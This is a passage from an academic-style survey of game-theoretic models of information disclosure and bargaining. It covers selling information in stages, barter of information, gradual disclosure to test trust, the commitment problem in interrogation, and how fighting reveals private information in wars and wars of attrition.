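With an initial belief of 0.5 and $g=1$, the firm will pay at most 0.5 on average. If it paid only competent agents, each of them could get 1. Selling tests in small steps shifts payments toward competent agents, but an incompetent agent still collects some money before failing.

Hörner and Skrzypacz show that a third party lets the agent extract the maximum surplus. For example, the firm could deposit 1 with an intermediary who gives the agent a conclusive test. The intermediary would give her the money if she passes and return it to the firm if she fails. The firm would still break even, and nobody would pay an incompetent agent. *Conditional Recall* describes a similar arrangement for a spy selling a list of names. The buyer pays an intermediary before checking the list and keeps the spy in custody during the check.

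A third party who sees the information might steal it. Stephenson and colleagues propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep outsiders from reading or changing what happens inside. An AI program acting for the inventor shows the invention to one acting for the investor. If the programs agree on a price, the environment releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. In the earlier example, the programs split the extra 40 equally, so the investor pays 60 and gains 20.

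Such hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers, $k$ of whom would have to collude to reconstruct it. If each colluding provider has a 10% chance of detection and would then pay a penalty, their formula implies that a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to about a ninth of the penalty. If five providers would have to collude, the secret can be worth about 3.5 times the penalty. For a more valuable invention, the inventor can disclose only the part that the system can protect. The programs may also evaluate the invention incorrectly, so the investor should cap the budget and the inventor's program should be able to reject a low price.

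Secure delivery doesn't prevent resale. Arrow noted that any buyer can end the seller's monopoly, because copying information costs little or nothing. In *Reselling Information* (2020), the first buyer immediately becomes the seller's competitor for every other customer. A seller who can't prevent resale has little incentive to acquire the information. The proposed solution again relies on timing. The seller uses delays in bargaining and the prospect of resale to get buyers to pay before they receive anything.

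### Whether selling in stages raises revenue

Selling gradually raises the competent agent's income only by lowering the incompetent agent's. Half of all agents are competent in the example, so the average payment is 0.50 in every row of the table. An agent who had to choose a selling method before learning whether she was competent would be indifferent between one test and a hundred.

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, make this point about Hörner and Skrzypacz's model and add that in some of its equilibria the agent sells everything at once. They also study sellers who have no private information. If such a seller starts with the same beliefs as the buyer, selling in stages never raises expected revenue, because the buyer will pay only for the expected improvement in their decision, and the total improvement is the same however the seller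 divides the information.

The result changes if the two sides openly disagree. In one example, a manager must decide whether to update a firewall and gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The manager is 90% sure that the firm's data are safe, while the seller of a security test thinks it equally likely that they are vulnerable. Neither knows the truth. Without the test, the manager would leave the firewall alone and expect to be right nine times out of ten, so a conclusive test is worth only 1/10 to the manager.

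The seller can start with a free test that always raises an alarm if the data are vulnerable and does so one time in nine if they are safe. If there is no alarm, the manager knows the data are safe and buys nothing. After an alarm, the manager thinks the data are equally likely to be safe or vulnerable and will pay 1/2 for a conclusive test.

The manager expects an alarm with probability 1/5, and so expects to pay 1/10, as before. The seller puts the probability of an alarm at 5/9 and expects to earn 5/18, almost three times as much. They agree on how the test works but disagree about how often the manager will come to want more information.

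The same reasoning explains the competent agent's gain. She knows that she will pass every test, while the firm thinks she may fail. In the two-test example, a seller who shared the firm's belief of 50% would expect to earn 0.50. Under Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's formulas, a seller who was 90% sure of a good result would expect 0.57, and the competent agent, who is certain of it, gets 0.59. Whether gradual sale raises expected revenue therefore depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it.

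If the two sides disagree strongly enough, each further round raises the seller's expected revenue, but by smaller and smaller amounts. In the firewall example, the revenue always stays below 1/2. The seller could reach 1/2 with a binding contract under which the manager paid 1 if the data proved vulnerable and nothing otherwise, since the seller would expect to receive 1/2, while the manager would expect to pay 1/10. Without such a contract, no sequence of tests can do as well, because the manager sometimes pays for a test that shows the data to be safe. If the contract could also require the seller to pay the manager when the data were safe, the two would be placing a bet, and the seller's expected revenue would have no limit.

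Rivera Mora and Rodriguez use the result to explain why lawyers and financial advisers offer free first consultations. They also apply it to online videos, where viewers watch advertisements in exchange for the content. If the creator and viewer disagree about what the video will show, the creator can get more viewing time by spreading the advertisements through the video than by putting them all at the start.

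A regulator who wants to protect buyers might therefore ban free samples. If the regulator's belief lay halfway between the manager's and the seller's, the regulator would expect the manager to pay 0.19 when the first test is free and 0.10 for the same information in a single sale. This argument depends on the two sides knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing. A manager who thought the seller's estimate reflected experience with similar firms would move towards it before buying anything, leaving less disagreement to exploit.

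### Exchanging information for information

People who can't pay money for information may be able to trade their own information for it. *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) studies this barter in a guessing game. A referee tosses two coins once, each with a 2/3 chance of landing heads. In every round, player 1 guesses how coin 1 landed and player 2 guesses how coin 2 landed, and a correct guess earns 1. Each player has seen only the other player's coin. They see each other's guesses but not their own earnings, and they can't talk.

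If the players ignore each other, both guess heads forever and earn 2/3 per round on average. If each knew how their own coin had landed, they would both earn 1. But they can pass on information only through their guesses. Player 1 could guess tails to indicate that coin 2 landed tails, but coin 1 probably landed heads, so this guess lowers player 1's expected earnings in that round from 2/3 to 1/3. Player 1 will accept that loss only if player 2 gives something in return later, but once player 2 knows how coin 2 landed, player 2 has no reason to.

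If both players know which round is the last, neither will disclose information in it by making a guess that lowers their own payoff, because the other can no longer reward them. Neither will then expect a reward for disclosing in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that 2/3 each is then the only equilibrium payoff. This problem doesn't arise when an agent sells tests for money, because she is paid in advance and the test costs her nothing.

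Exchange is possible if there is no known last round. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and player 1 has just made a guess that loses them 1/3 in expected payoff. Player 2 compensates player 1 by making the next guess slightly informative. About 99% of the time, player 2 makes the guess that looks best for themselves, and player 1's belief that coin 1 landed heads rises from 66.7% to 67.0%. This small improvement makes up for the lost 1/3 because it lasts for the rest of the game. In the other 1% of cases, player 2 makes the guess that lowers their own expected payoff, and player 1 now thinks that tails has a probability of 2/3. Player 1 is no better at guessing than before, but player 2 has taken a loss, so player 1 must now compensate player 2 in the same way. The exchange ends as soon as the player who owes compensation makes the guess that looks best for themselves. This usually happens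 quickly, but the players can't know in advance which round will be the last.

These repayments reveal very little by themselves. Most of the information can come out in the first two rounds, when player 1 makes an informative guess and player 2 answers with another. This works because a costly guess has the same cost however much it reveals. The players then use small repayments to cover the costs of the first two guesses. They can't make each other completely certain, because a player with nothing left to learn can't be repaid. With a discount factor of 0.99, repayment works as long as neither player is more than about 99% sure.

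As the players become more patient, the equilibrium payoffs come to include every pair of average payoffs between 2/3 and 1. The players can therefore disclose almost all their information with negligible delay, even though the exchange must be open-ended. Rosenberg and colleagues contrast this with people taking turns contributing to a shared project, where a larger contribution always costs more.

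For a trade to happen, both players must have something useful to offer. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 3/4 chance that coin 1 landed heads, and player 2 has a clue that is right two times out of three. The clue would either raise that probability to 6/7 or lower it to 3/5. Player 1 would guess heads either way, so would give up nothing to get the clue. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the players to executives at two companies who are barred from trading their own firm's shares when they have inside information. Each could use their trades to pass hints to the other without exchanging messages.

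### Disclosing a little to test the recipient

A small disclosure can also reveal whether the recipient is trustworthy. Xu (2021), in *A model of gradual information disclosure*, studies a financial expert who knows of investment opportunities but can't exploit them efficiently alone. An investor could, but might keep all the profit. Aligned investors always cooperate, while biased ones betray the expert when they gain from it. The expert doesn't know which type the investor is and has no contract for protection. In another of Xu's examples, a carmaker entering a country with weak legal protection might first transfer some preliminary technology to see how its local partner behaves.

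A two-round version shows the trade-off. Suppose all the information is worth 0.3 to an expert who uses it alone. If the investor cooperates, each side gets 0.5. An investor who betrays the expert takes 1 and leaves the expert nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the investor is aligned.

The expert would get 0.25 on average by disclosing everything at once, less than the 0.30 from using the information alone. The expert can do better by disclosing about 64% of the information in the first round. A biased investor is then indifferent between stealing this part and cooperating in the hope of stealing the rest. In equilibrium, biased investors betray the expert a third of the time. If the investor cooperates, the expert's belief that the investor is aligned rises to 60%, just enough to make the expert willing to disclose the rest. If the investor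 betrays, the expert uses the rest alone. The expert's average payoff is 0.36.

With these numbers, an expert who thinks the chance that the investor is aligned is below 38% discloses nothing, and one who thinks it is above 95% discloses everything immediately. Xu proves that the full model, which has no fixed number of rounds, also has two such cut-offs and an essentially unique equilibrium. Between the cut-offs, the expert discloses gradually. The more the expert trusts the investor at the start, the sooner the process ends, because further testing delays the profits.

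The expert would gain from being able to commit to a disclosure plan. If the expert in the example could promise to disclose the rest after any cooperation, however doubtful the investor still seemed, biased investors would always cooperate in the first round, and the expert's payoff would rise to 0.40. Xu finds that in the best plan with full commitment, the biased investor cooperates in every round except the last, so the final disclosure in effect rewards earlier cooperation. Committing only to a deadline can also help at intermediate levels of trust, because a biased investor who expects to receive everything by then has less reason to steal early.

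### When the listener cannot promise to stop asking

Revealing part of what one knows can also invite demands for the rest. Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, study an interrogator who uses torture to get information from a suspect who may know nothing. An informed suspect can reveal any amount of verifiable information, such as the location of a bomb. Torture harms the suspect, and the interrogator also dislikes using it, partly for moral reasons. The interrogator can commit to a threat for only one period at a time.

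The interrogator would like to promise to stop once the suspect has given up a certain amount, but cannot keep that promise. After a first admission, the interrogator knows that the suspect is informed, and this gives the interrogator a strong reason to demand more. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In one equilibrium, the suspect never says anything because a first admission would lead to the loss of everything else, and the interrogator, expecting silence, never uses torture. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda manual that warns captives that giving a little information will make the torture worse.

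The second promise is to continue for as long as the suspect stays silent. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the suspect knows nothing, and eventually the interrogator no longer finds it worthwhile to continue. An informed suspect can therefore hope to outlast the interrogator, as in a war of attrition.

Baliga and Ely show that this limits how long torture can last. Suppose half of all suspects are informed, and each period of torture costs the suspect 2 and the interrogator 1. With $j$ periods to go, an informed suspect will give up information worth at most $2j$, because holding out would cost no more than that. For the interrogator to break even, the chance of a confession in that period must be at least $1/(2j+1)$. Uninformed suspects never confess, so at least half of all suspects are still silent in every period. But no more than half can ever confess, so

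$$\frac12\left(\frac13+\frac15+\frac17+\cdots\right)\le\frac12$$

The sum in brackets stays below 1 for six terms and exceeds 1 with the seventh. The interrogator will therefore use torture for at most six periods and can extract information worth at most 12, even if the suspect knows something worth 1,000. With full commitment and enough time, the interrogator could extract all the suspect's information.

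The limit of six periods doesn't depend on how long a period is, because shortening the period reduces both sides' losses in the same proportion. Torture can last at most six days if the interrogator reconsiders once a day, but only six hours if the interrogator reconsiders every hour, which makes the threat worth far less. As the periods become very short, the value of torture to the interrogator falls to zero.

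A known deadline, as in the ticking-bomb example, makes the first promise partly credible because little time remains for further demands after a late confession. But the interrogator then has to wait until near the deadline to begin. Baliga and Ely find that torture is worth less to the interrogator with a deadline than in the best equilibrium without one.

Payment works better than threats when the interrogator can commit for only a short time. An interrogator who pays for information piece by piece gets something for each payment, and so has no reason to stop early. Baliga and Ely show that this method still works when each payment is small and the next one follows almost immediately.

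## Fighting as a way of finding out

An interrogator who uses torture can't tell whether a suspect is stubborn or ignorant. States at war have a similar problem, except that both sides suffer and each usually hides information, such as the strength of its army or the losses it is willing to bear. Political scientists use this hidden information to explain why wars begin and why most end before either side collapses.

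### Why some settlement beats war

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why the two sides don't settle beforehand and avoid the losses. Suppose two states dispute \$100. If they fight, each pays \$20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth \$30 to each. Any division that gives each side more than \$30 is better for both than fighting.

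More generally, let $p$ be the probability that state A would defeat state B, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be their costs of war as shares of the prize. If neither likes or dislikes risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

This bargaining range is as wide as the two costs added together, which is 40% of the prize in the example. It exists even when one side is much more powerful. If A would win with probability 0.9, the range runs from 70% of the prize to all of it.

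The argument has three premises. There is some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Neither leader prefers a gamble on total victory to a certain share with the same average value. And the states can divide the prize finely enough to reach a point inside the range. The last premise looks the weakest, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or another issue to the deal. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which a good deal exists but one side would have a reason to break it.

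### Why states can't just ask

The range disappears if each side is certain that it would win, because each then expects \$80 from a war over \$100. But two rational states with the same information would estimate the same odds. If their estimates differ, at least one of them knows something that the other doesn't, and they would find the range again if they shared it.

War is also possible when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A can make only one offer and knows that fighting would cost B either \$20 or \$5, but not which. B would accept \$30 in the first case and \$45 in the second. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is high, offering \$30 earns A \$62 on average, counting the 20% chance of a war that is worth \$30 to A. Offering \$45 guarantees A \$55. A therefore makes the lower offer and risks war.

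A could ask B what fighting would cost it, but B would say \$5 whatever the true cost. Fearon shows that if announcements cost B nothing and A doesn't choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says.

Fearon finds this problem in the July 1914 crisis. The Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warning had little effect. The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

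Leaders can make a threat more credible by mobilising troops, stationing them abroad or staking their political standing on it. Such acts are convincing if a less determined state would be afraid to copy them, for example because they make war more likely. A state may therefore risk war to prove that it would fight.

Fighting provides two further kinds of evidence. A state that keeps fighting shows that it would rather bear the losses than accept the last offer, and the results of battles show how strong it is, whatever its leaders say.

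### What refusals and battles teach

An earlier article by Powell, *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), separates uncertainty about the cost of fighting from uncertainty about relative power. Powell studies a war in which the less informed state makes the offers, and the two sides can fight a round after each refusal.

If A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, it learns nothing about that cost from battles, because the cost doesn't affect how they go. A learns only from B's refusals, and it improves its offers step by step, much as a seller lowers its price in the screening model. If A can make offers much faster than the armies can fight, the Coase conjecture applies. In the \$100 example, A then has to start close to the \$45 that a low-cost B would accept, and there is little fighting.

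If A doesn't know how strong B is, A can learn from battles even when nobody makes an offer. Suppose a strong B has a 5% chance of collapsing in any given month of war and a weak B has a 20% chance. If A initially thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong, that estimate rises to 41% after six months without a collapse.

Frequent offers also help less in this case, because B's strength determines what war is worth to both A and B. The problem resembles the sale of a used car whose condition only the owner knows, where long delays are possible even when offers are very frequent.

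### When a war has taught enough

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, objects that in an earlier version of Powell's model, the uninformed state could never become more optimistic as the war went on. In Slantchev's model, either state can win each battle. The two states, A and B, fight over a number of forts and take turns making offers. After each refusal they fight a battle, and the winner takes a fort. A state that loses every fort loses the war. B knows how likely it is to win a battle, but A doesn't.

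A can learn how strong B is from B's behaviour in negotiations and from the results of battles. B can manipulate its offers and refusals, but a weak B can't win battles as often as a strong one. Even a weak army wins sometimes, so battles alone never show for certain whether B is strong.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations: A Correction* (Slantchev 2006) fixes an error in the original article. In the original equilibrium, a moderately strong B made a reasonable offer and a strong B made an absurd one. But a reasonable offer would show A that B was only moderately strong, and A would then insist on better terms. If B is patient enough, it therefore makes an absurd offer whether it is strong or moderately strong, and A has to find out which type it faces through battles and its own offers.

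In Slantchev's numerical example, A wins 95% of battles against a weak opponent, 75% against a moderately strong one and 15% against a strong one. A initially considers these types 60%, 36% and 4% likely. It opens with an offer that only a weak B would accept, so a refusal raises the probability that B is strong to 10%. A battle follows, then an absurd counteroffer from B, then another battle. Suppose there are ten forts and A started with six of them. By Slantchev's formulas, A then makes one of these proposals:

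| Result of the two battles for A | Belief that B is strong | Share that A asks for | Who would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 0.4% | 46% | A moderately strong B |
| One win, one defeat | 7% | 35% | A moderately strong B |
| Two defeats | 56% | 24% | Any B |

A's demand depends on its military position as well as its belief about whether B is strong. After two defeats, A stops trying to find out and offers terms that even a strong B would accept.

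Let $q$ be A's belief that B is strong once it has ruled out the weak type. A makes an offer that a strong B would refuse only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times\frac{g\,D}{L}$$

$\delta$ is the discount factor, and $g$ is the difference between A's chances of winning a battle against the two remaining types. $D$ is how much more a strong B could demand after winning the next battle than after losing it, and $L$ is the two sides' combined loss from each round of fighting. When A has six forts, the condition holds as long as $q$ is at most 30%. If A won 20% of its battles against a moderately strong B instead of 75%, the limit would fall to about 3%. A would then settle immediately at a belief of 10%, because the two types would be too similar for it to be worth fighting a battle to tell them apart.

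A war ends once fighting has made the two sides agree closely enough on how likely each outcome is that neither would gain by fighting on. They don't have to agree on who would eventually win, and some uncertainty can remain. After two defeats in the example, there is still a 44% chance that A is conceding more than it needs to.

A side can therefore rationally start a war it expects to lose. If A thinks B may be stronger than it is, B can fight briefly and then accept better terms than A would have offered if it had known B's true strength.

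### Why patience can prevent war or prolong it

Patient states fight longer in Slantchev's model because they care more about the terms they will eventually get. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008). They argue that if states can make counteroffers and are patient enough, private information may delay an agreement without causing a war.

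In the one-offer example, a low-cost B had to choose between \$30 and a war worth \$45. Suppose B can instead refuse, wait a month without attacking, and then ask for \$50. If B expects A to agree, and a month's delay reduces the deal's value by 1%, waiting is worth \$49.50, so B doesn't attack. B would attack only if the delay reduced the deal's value by more than 10%. A may suspect a bluff and take some time to agree, but a war would be worth only \$30 to A, so A has good reason to keep talking.

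This requires that both sides can make offers while they are still at peace, and that waiting for an answer does them little harm. Private information can still lead to war if a state is in a hurry, or if its opponent seizes territory first and it must either accept the loss or fight. Private information can also explain why crises drag on without a war. The objection is weaker once a war has begun, since armies usually keep fighting while diplomats wait for a reply. In Slantchev's model, every refusal leads to a battle, so waiting for better terms means more fighting.

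### Capabilities that are more useful as secrets

In the cases discussed so far, a strong state would prove its strength if it could. Fearon noticed that states also have a motive to hide military plans from each other, but he did not work out its logic. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's weaknesses than Russia had about Japan's strengths. If Japan had shown Russia this evidence, Russia might have made concessions, but it would also have learned which weaknesses to fix.

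Lindsey (2015) studies this motive in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, using a model where proof is free and completely convincing. In the usual models, such proof would lead to unravelling and prevent war.

Something like this happened at Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862, during the American Civil War. A Confederate army had surrounded a much smaller Union force, whose commander refused to surrender until a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. He then surrendered without another battle. The Confederates could safely show their guns, presumably because such a small garrison couldn't have done much with the information.

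Proof is more dangerous when the enemy can use it to choose a better defence. Suppose an attacker can use a well-known route or a second route whose quality only the attacker knows. A strong attacker uses the second route because it is better than the known one, while a weak attacker, whose second route is worse, uses the known one. The defender must choose which route to guard.

| Attacker | Chance of winning if the defender guards the known route | Chance of winning if the defender guards the second route | Share in a settlement after proof |
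|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Suppose war makes each side lose the equivalent of 4% of the prize, and the defender guards the known route 60% of the time. A strong attacker that fights wins with probability 57.5%, so it expects 53.5% of the prize after that loss. It could get only 50% by proving its strength, so it keeps its secret and fights. A weak attacker expects 40% whether it fights or settles, so it sometimes fights too. Attackers whose two routes are equally good can get 45% by settling but would expect only 42% from war, so they provide proof and settle.

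By Lindsey's equations, if 5% of attackers are strong and 50% are weak, the weak ones fight one time in eight and the overall chance of war is about 11%. If only strong attackers fought, the defender would know to guard the second route, and strong attackers would do better to settle.

The defender could prevent war by offering about 43% at the start. Weak attackers would accept, and strong ones would prove their strength and settle, because they could no longer expect to surprise the defender often enough to make hiding it worthwhile. But when strong attackers are this rare, the defender does better by risking war.

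A weak state in Lindsey's model wants the enemy to defend the wrong place, rather than to get a better settlement by bluffing, so overestimating an opponent can also lead to war. In 1756, Britain greatly overestimated the threat of a French invasion across the Channel. According to Lindsey, it kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and left Minorca poorly defended, and France took the island.

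In the Gulf War of 1991, the United States kept a strength secret. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, but only 3,000 to 5,000 from an attack through the desert on Iraq's western flank. The United States could easily have shown Iraq that satellite navigation made the flank attack possible, since most of the receivers it used were commercial models. But Iraq could then have moved its defences. This is good evidence that the United States had a motive to hide its strength, though it doesn't show that Iraq would have left Kuwait if it had known.

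Iraq later had a weakness to hide, its lack of weapons of mass destruction. Fearon suggests in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that Saddam Hussein thought any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also help it undermine his regime, for example by revealing this weakness to his rivals at home. As in Lindsey's model, proof was possible but dangerous. In the model, the danger is that the enemy will improve its military plans, whereas Hussein feared that proof would encourage his opponents.

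### Wars that last for years

Long wars are hard to explain if fighting is so informative. In Slantchev's example, a state facing a moderately strong opponent would need only about three battles, on average, to reduce its belief that the opponent is strong from 10% to 1%. In the variation where the two types of opponent fight almost equally well, the state would need more than 250 battles, but it would settle instead of fighting to learn which type it faces.

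Slantchev accepts that long wars should be rare. They might still occur if the uncertainty is extreme, if an innovation changes the balance of power, or if allies distrust each other. In the Second World War, the Western Allies feared that accepting anything less than Germany's unconditional surrender would split their alliance with the Soviet Union.

Another explanation, from Lindsey, is that battles may soon show how strong each army is, but a war keeps creating opportunities for surprise, and each new plan is new private information. Lindsey also notes that the evidence on whether beliefs converge during wars is mixed. He cites models by Jean-Pierre and Catherine Langlois in which the two sides' offers may fail to converge even though their beliefs do.

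States may also keep fighting because neither trusts the other to respect a peace agreement, even if both know everything relevant. Powell suggests that such commitment problems can help explain what private information doesn't. But Fearon points out that if distrust were the only cause, wars would end only when one side won or when something outside the conflict, such as a third party's intervention, made an agreement enforceable. Yet most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars, and not all of these involve a third party. So distrust alone doesn't explain a war that lasts for years and then ends in a compromise, and neither does a single secret that the first few battles would reveal.

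## When events or outsiders supply the information

Armies learn about each other by fighting, but they also get information from other sources. A new survey may change what a disputed territory seems to be worth, public opinion may turn, or a third country may publish what it knows. Such information sometimes prolongs a contest, even though ignorance is a common cause of delay.

### Knowing one's own stakes

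In most of the models so far, players know exactly what the prize is worth to them, but governments often don't. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies two parties who escalate a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster, such as the use of nuclear weapons, occurs. A party that concedes gets 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus its own stake, which is the extra benefit of prevailing. In a disaster, both get 0. Neither party knows how far they can escalate before disaster strikes. Suppose each stake is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other.

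If neither party learns its own stake, both act on the average of 0.5. We measure escalation by accumulated risk, so disaster has a hazard rate of 1. The risk of losing the safe payoff of 1 then works like the steady loss from waiting in an ordinary war of attrition, so in the symmetric randomised equilibrium each party concedes at a hazard rate of 1/0.5, or 2. The combined concession rate is therefore 4, and the chance of a peaceful end is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80.

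Now suppose each party privately learns its own stake. By the earlier formula, a party with stake $x$ concedes when the accumulated risk reaches $-x-\ln(1-x)$. The chance of getting that far without disaster is $(1-x)e^x$. The party with the lower stake concedes first, and the lower of two stakes has density $2(1-x)$. The chance of a peaceful end is therefore

$$\int_0^1 2(1-x)\,(1-x)e^x\,dx = 2(2e-5)\approx 0.87$$

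Each party's expected payoff also rises, from 1 to about 1.15.

A simpler case, in which each stake is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, shows why. A party that learns its stake is 0 concedes at once, and three times out of four at least one party does. If both stakes are 1, the parties fight harder than if they hadn't learned their stakes, and the chance of peace is only 2/3. But both stakes are 1 only one time in four, so the overall chance of peace is 0.92. Better information makes some parties more stubborn and others less so, and a single party that doesn't care much is enough to end the confrontation. On average, each party plans to run as much risk as it would without the information.

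Sorokin and Winter prove that any improvement in both parties' knowledge of their own stakes raises the chance of peace and both parties' expected payoffs. If stakes range from 0 to 10, for example, full information raises the chance of peace from 29% to 53%.

Higher stakes have the opposite effect because they make every party hold out longer. If high stakes become more common, so that the average rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the chance of peace between informed parties falls from 0.87 to 0.81. Their expected payoffs also fall, from 1.15 to 1.12, even though winning is worth more. Making each step of escalation safer, for example with a hotline or a buffer zone, has no effect on the chance of peace, because the parties take more steps until they have run the same total risk.

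The opponent learns nothing in this model, so the result does not support openness between enemies. The result also requires the two stakes to be independent. If both sides want the same oil field and neither knows how much oil it holds, each could learn about its own stake from the other's estimate, and Sorokin and Winter make no claim about such cases. They compare parties who are well informed from the start with parties who never are, but parties who expected a better estimate next month might hold out until it arrived.

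### Informing only one side

Sorokin and Winter select one equilibrium with the usual assumption that there is a tiny chance a party never concedes. In that equilibrium, if the parties start out alike, slightly improving one party's information raises the chance of peace half as much as making the same improvement for both.

If the parties start out unequally informed, informing the one that knows less can make peace less likely. Suppose party 2 knows its stake exactly and party 1 knows almost nothing about its own, so party 1 nearly always estimates it at about 0.5. Party 2's stake could be close to 1, but party 1's estimate almost never is. Myatt's result about perceived strength therefore applies, and party 1 gives in almost immediately to most opponents. The chance of peace is above 99.99%. If party 1 learns a little more, it will sometimes find that it has a good deal to fight for, which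 makes it a more serious opponent and lowers the chance of peace. When both parties know their stakes, the chance is back to 87%.

The near-certain peace in this example comes from one side's surrender. Sorokin and Winter don't say which arrangement is better for the parties. They also leave open whether a *large* improvement on one side can reduce the chance of peace when the parties start out alike. They have searched numerically and found no such case.

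### Outsiders who want the fight to continue

A ruler may want two opposition groups to keep fighting each other, and an employer may profit from a feud between groups of workers. In *Fomenting Conflict*, Szydlowski (2023) studies such an outsider, the sender, who wants a war of attrition to last as long as possible. Two players take losses while they fight, until one quits or a decisive battle occurs at a random time. The stronger player would win that battle. The sender knows which player is stronger, but the players don't. They share a belief about it, which changes as public news arrives. The sender can prove the truth or withhold it, but can't lie.

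In Szydlowski's numerical example, player 2 quits when the belief that player 1 is stronger rises above about 70%, and player 1 quits when it falls below about 30%. Between these thresholds, the sender says nothing. Suppose the belief stands at 72%. If player 1 really is stronger, the sender announces this with a small probability and otherwise stays silent. Silence therefore lowers the belief slightly. If the overall chance of an announcement is about 7%, silence lowers it to 70%, because the beliefs after an announcement and after silence must average 72%, weighted by their probabilities. In the other 93% of cases, player 2 fights on. At the lower threshold, the sender keeps player 1 fighting in the same way. Szydlowski calls this alternation "shifting rhetoric", because the sender makes each player look weaker at some times and stronger at others.

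Information that keeps player 2 in the war discourages player 1. Without the sender, player 2 would quit at 70% and player 1 would collect the whole prize, worth 1. With the sender, player 1 usually has to keep fighting, and its expected payoff at 70% is only about 0.24. Player 1 fights through bad news partly in the hope of reaching 70%, so it now gives up sooner. Szydlowski proves that, holding fixed when the opponent quits, no other disclosure policy would make fighting less attractive to either player.

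If the two quitting points move close enough together, the sender does worse than it would with nothing to disclose. Szydlowski calls this a disclosure trap. It doesn't occur in the numerical example, where news arrives so slowly that a losing player has little hope of a reversal anyway, so the quitting points hardly move and the sender succeeds in prolonging the war.

A sender who could make binding promises would do better by saying nothing until one player was close to quitting, then making a single disclosure that ended the war whatever it revealed. Suppose the belief that player 1 is stronger has fallen to 20%. The disclosure might either prove that player 2 is stronger or, with probability 2/7, raise the belief to 70%, at which point player 2 quits. That chance gives player 1 a reason to hold on until the disclosure. Without a binding promise, the players wouldn't expect the sender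 to make this disclosure, because by then the sender would rather keep the war going.

If the sender instead wants player 1 to win, delay does not help, and the war ends at once. Suppose the belief starts at 50% and player 2 would quit at 70%. A sender who can commit discloses just enough to move the belief to either 70% or zero, and player 1 wins five times out of seven. Without commitment, player 2 would wait at 70% rather than quit, because if a little bad news about player 1 then arrived, the sender would try another disclosure, which might let player 2 win. Player 2 quits only when certain, so the sender reveals everything and player 1 wins half the time.

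### When conditions change in full view

In Szydlowski's model, news is about a fact that never changes. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, lets conditions change, as market shares do in a price war. Both players can see the current state. A high state makes fighting worse for player 1 and better for player 2, and a low state does the reverse. If the state has no tendency to return to the middle, and a bad enough state would force either player out, there is a single equilibrium, in which player 1 surrenders when the state rises above one threshold, player 2 surrenders when it falls below a lower one, and both fight in between.

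In one of Gieczewski's examples, the prize is worth 2, and fighting costs player 1 $5+\theta$ and player 2 $5-\theta$ per unit of time, where $\theta$ is the state. It moves at random with a variance of 1 per unit of time. If the players don't discount the future, the thresholds are $a$ and $-a$, where

$$10a^2+\tfrac{2}{3}a^3=1$$

so $a$ is about 0.31. Starting from zero, each player wins half the time, the war lasts 0.10 units of time on average, and each player expects a net gain of 0.51. If the costs stayed at 5, the war in the randomised equilibrium would last twice as long on average, and the players would expect to gain nothing.

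Players here fight in the hope that conditions will turn in their favour, so holding out reveals nothing about them. If two firms are in a price war because each doubts the other's finances, opening the books could end it at once, but this would make no difference if both are waiting to see how the market develops. In the ordinary and reputational models, the war is most likely to end right at the start, whereas very short wars are rare in Gieczewski's model because the state needs time to reach a threshold.

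A partial concession is also less dangerous here than in reputational bargaining, because it can't reveal weakness. It helps the conceder if it reduces the opponent's reason to fight by more than the conceder's own. A government might give up a province that matters far more to the rebels than to itself, and then face a weaker rebellion over the rest. If the prize is money, which both sides value equally, partial concessions never help.

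Georgiadis and colleagues obtained a different result because the changing conditions in their model, such as the total size of a market, help or hurt both sides together. In their equilibria, everyone knows in advance who will quit first, whereas either side may quit first in Gieczewski's model.

### Bargaining while news arrives

In the used-car example, the buyer and seller could waste 14 years because the buyer learned about quality only from refusals. A buyer who waited that long would surely hear something from other sources. *Bargaining and News* (Daley and Green, 2020) adds a steady flow of public news about quality. In one of its examples, a large firm wants to buy a start-up and can watch how the start-up's product performs.

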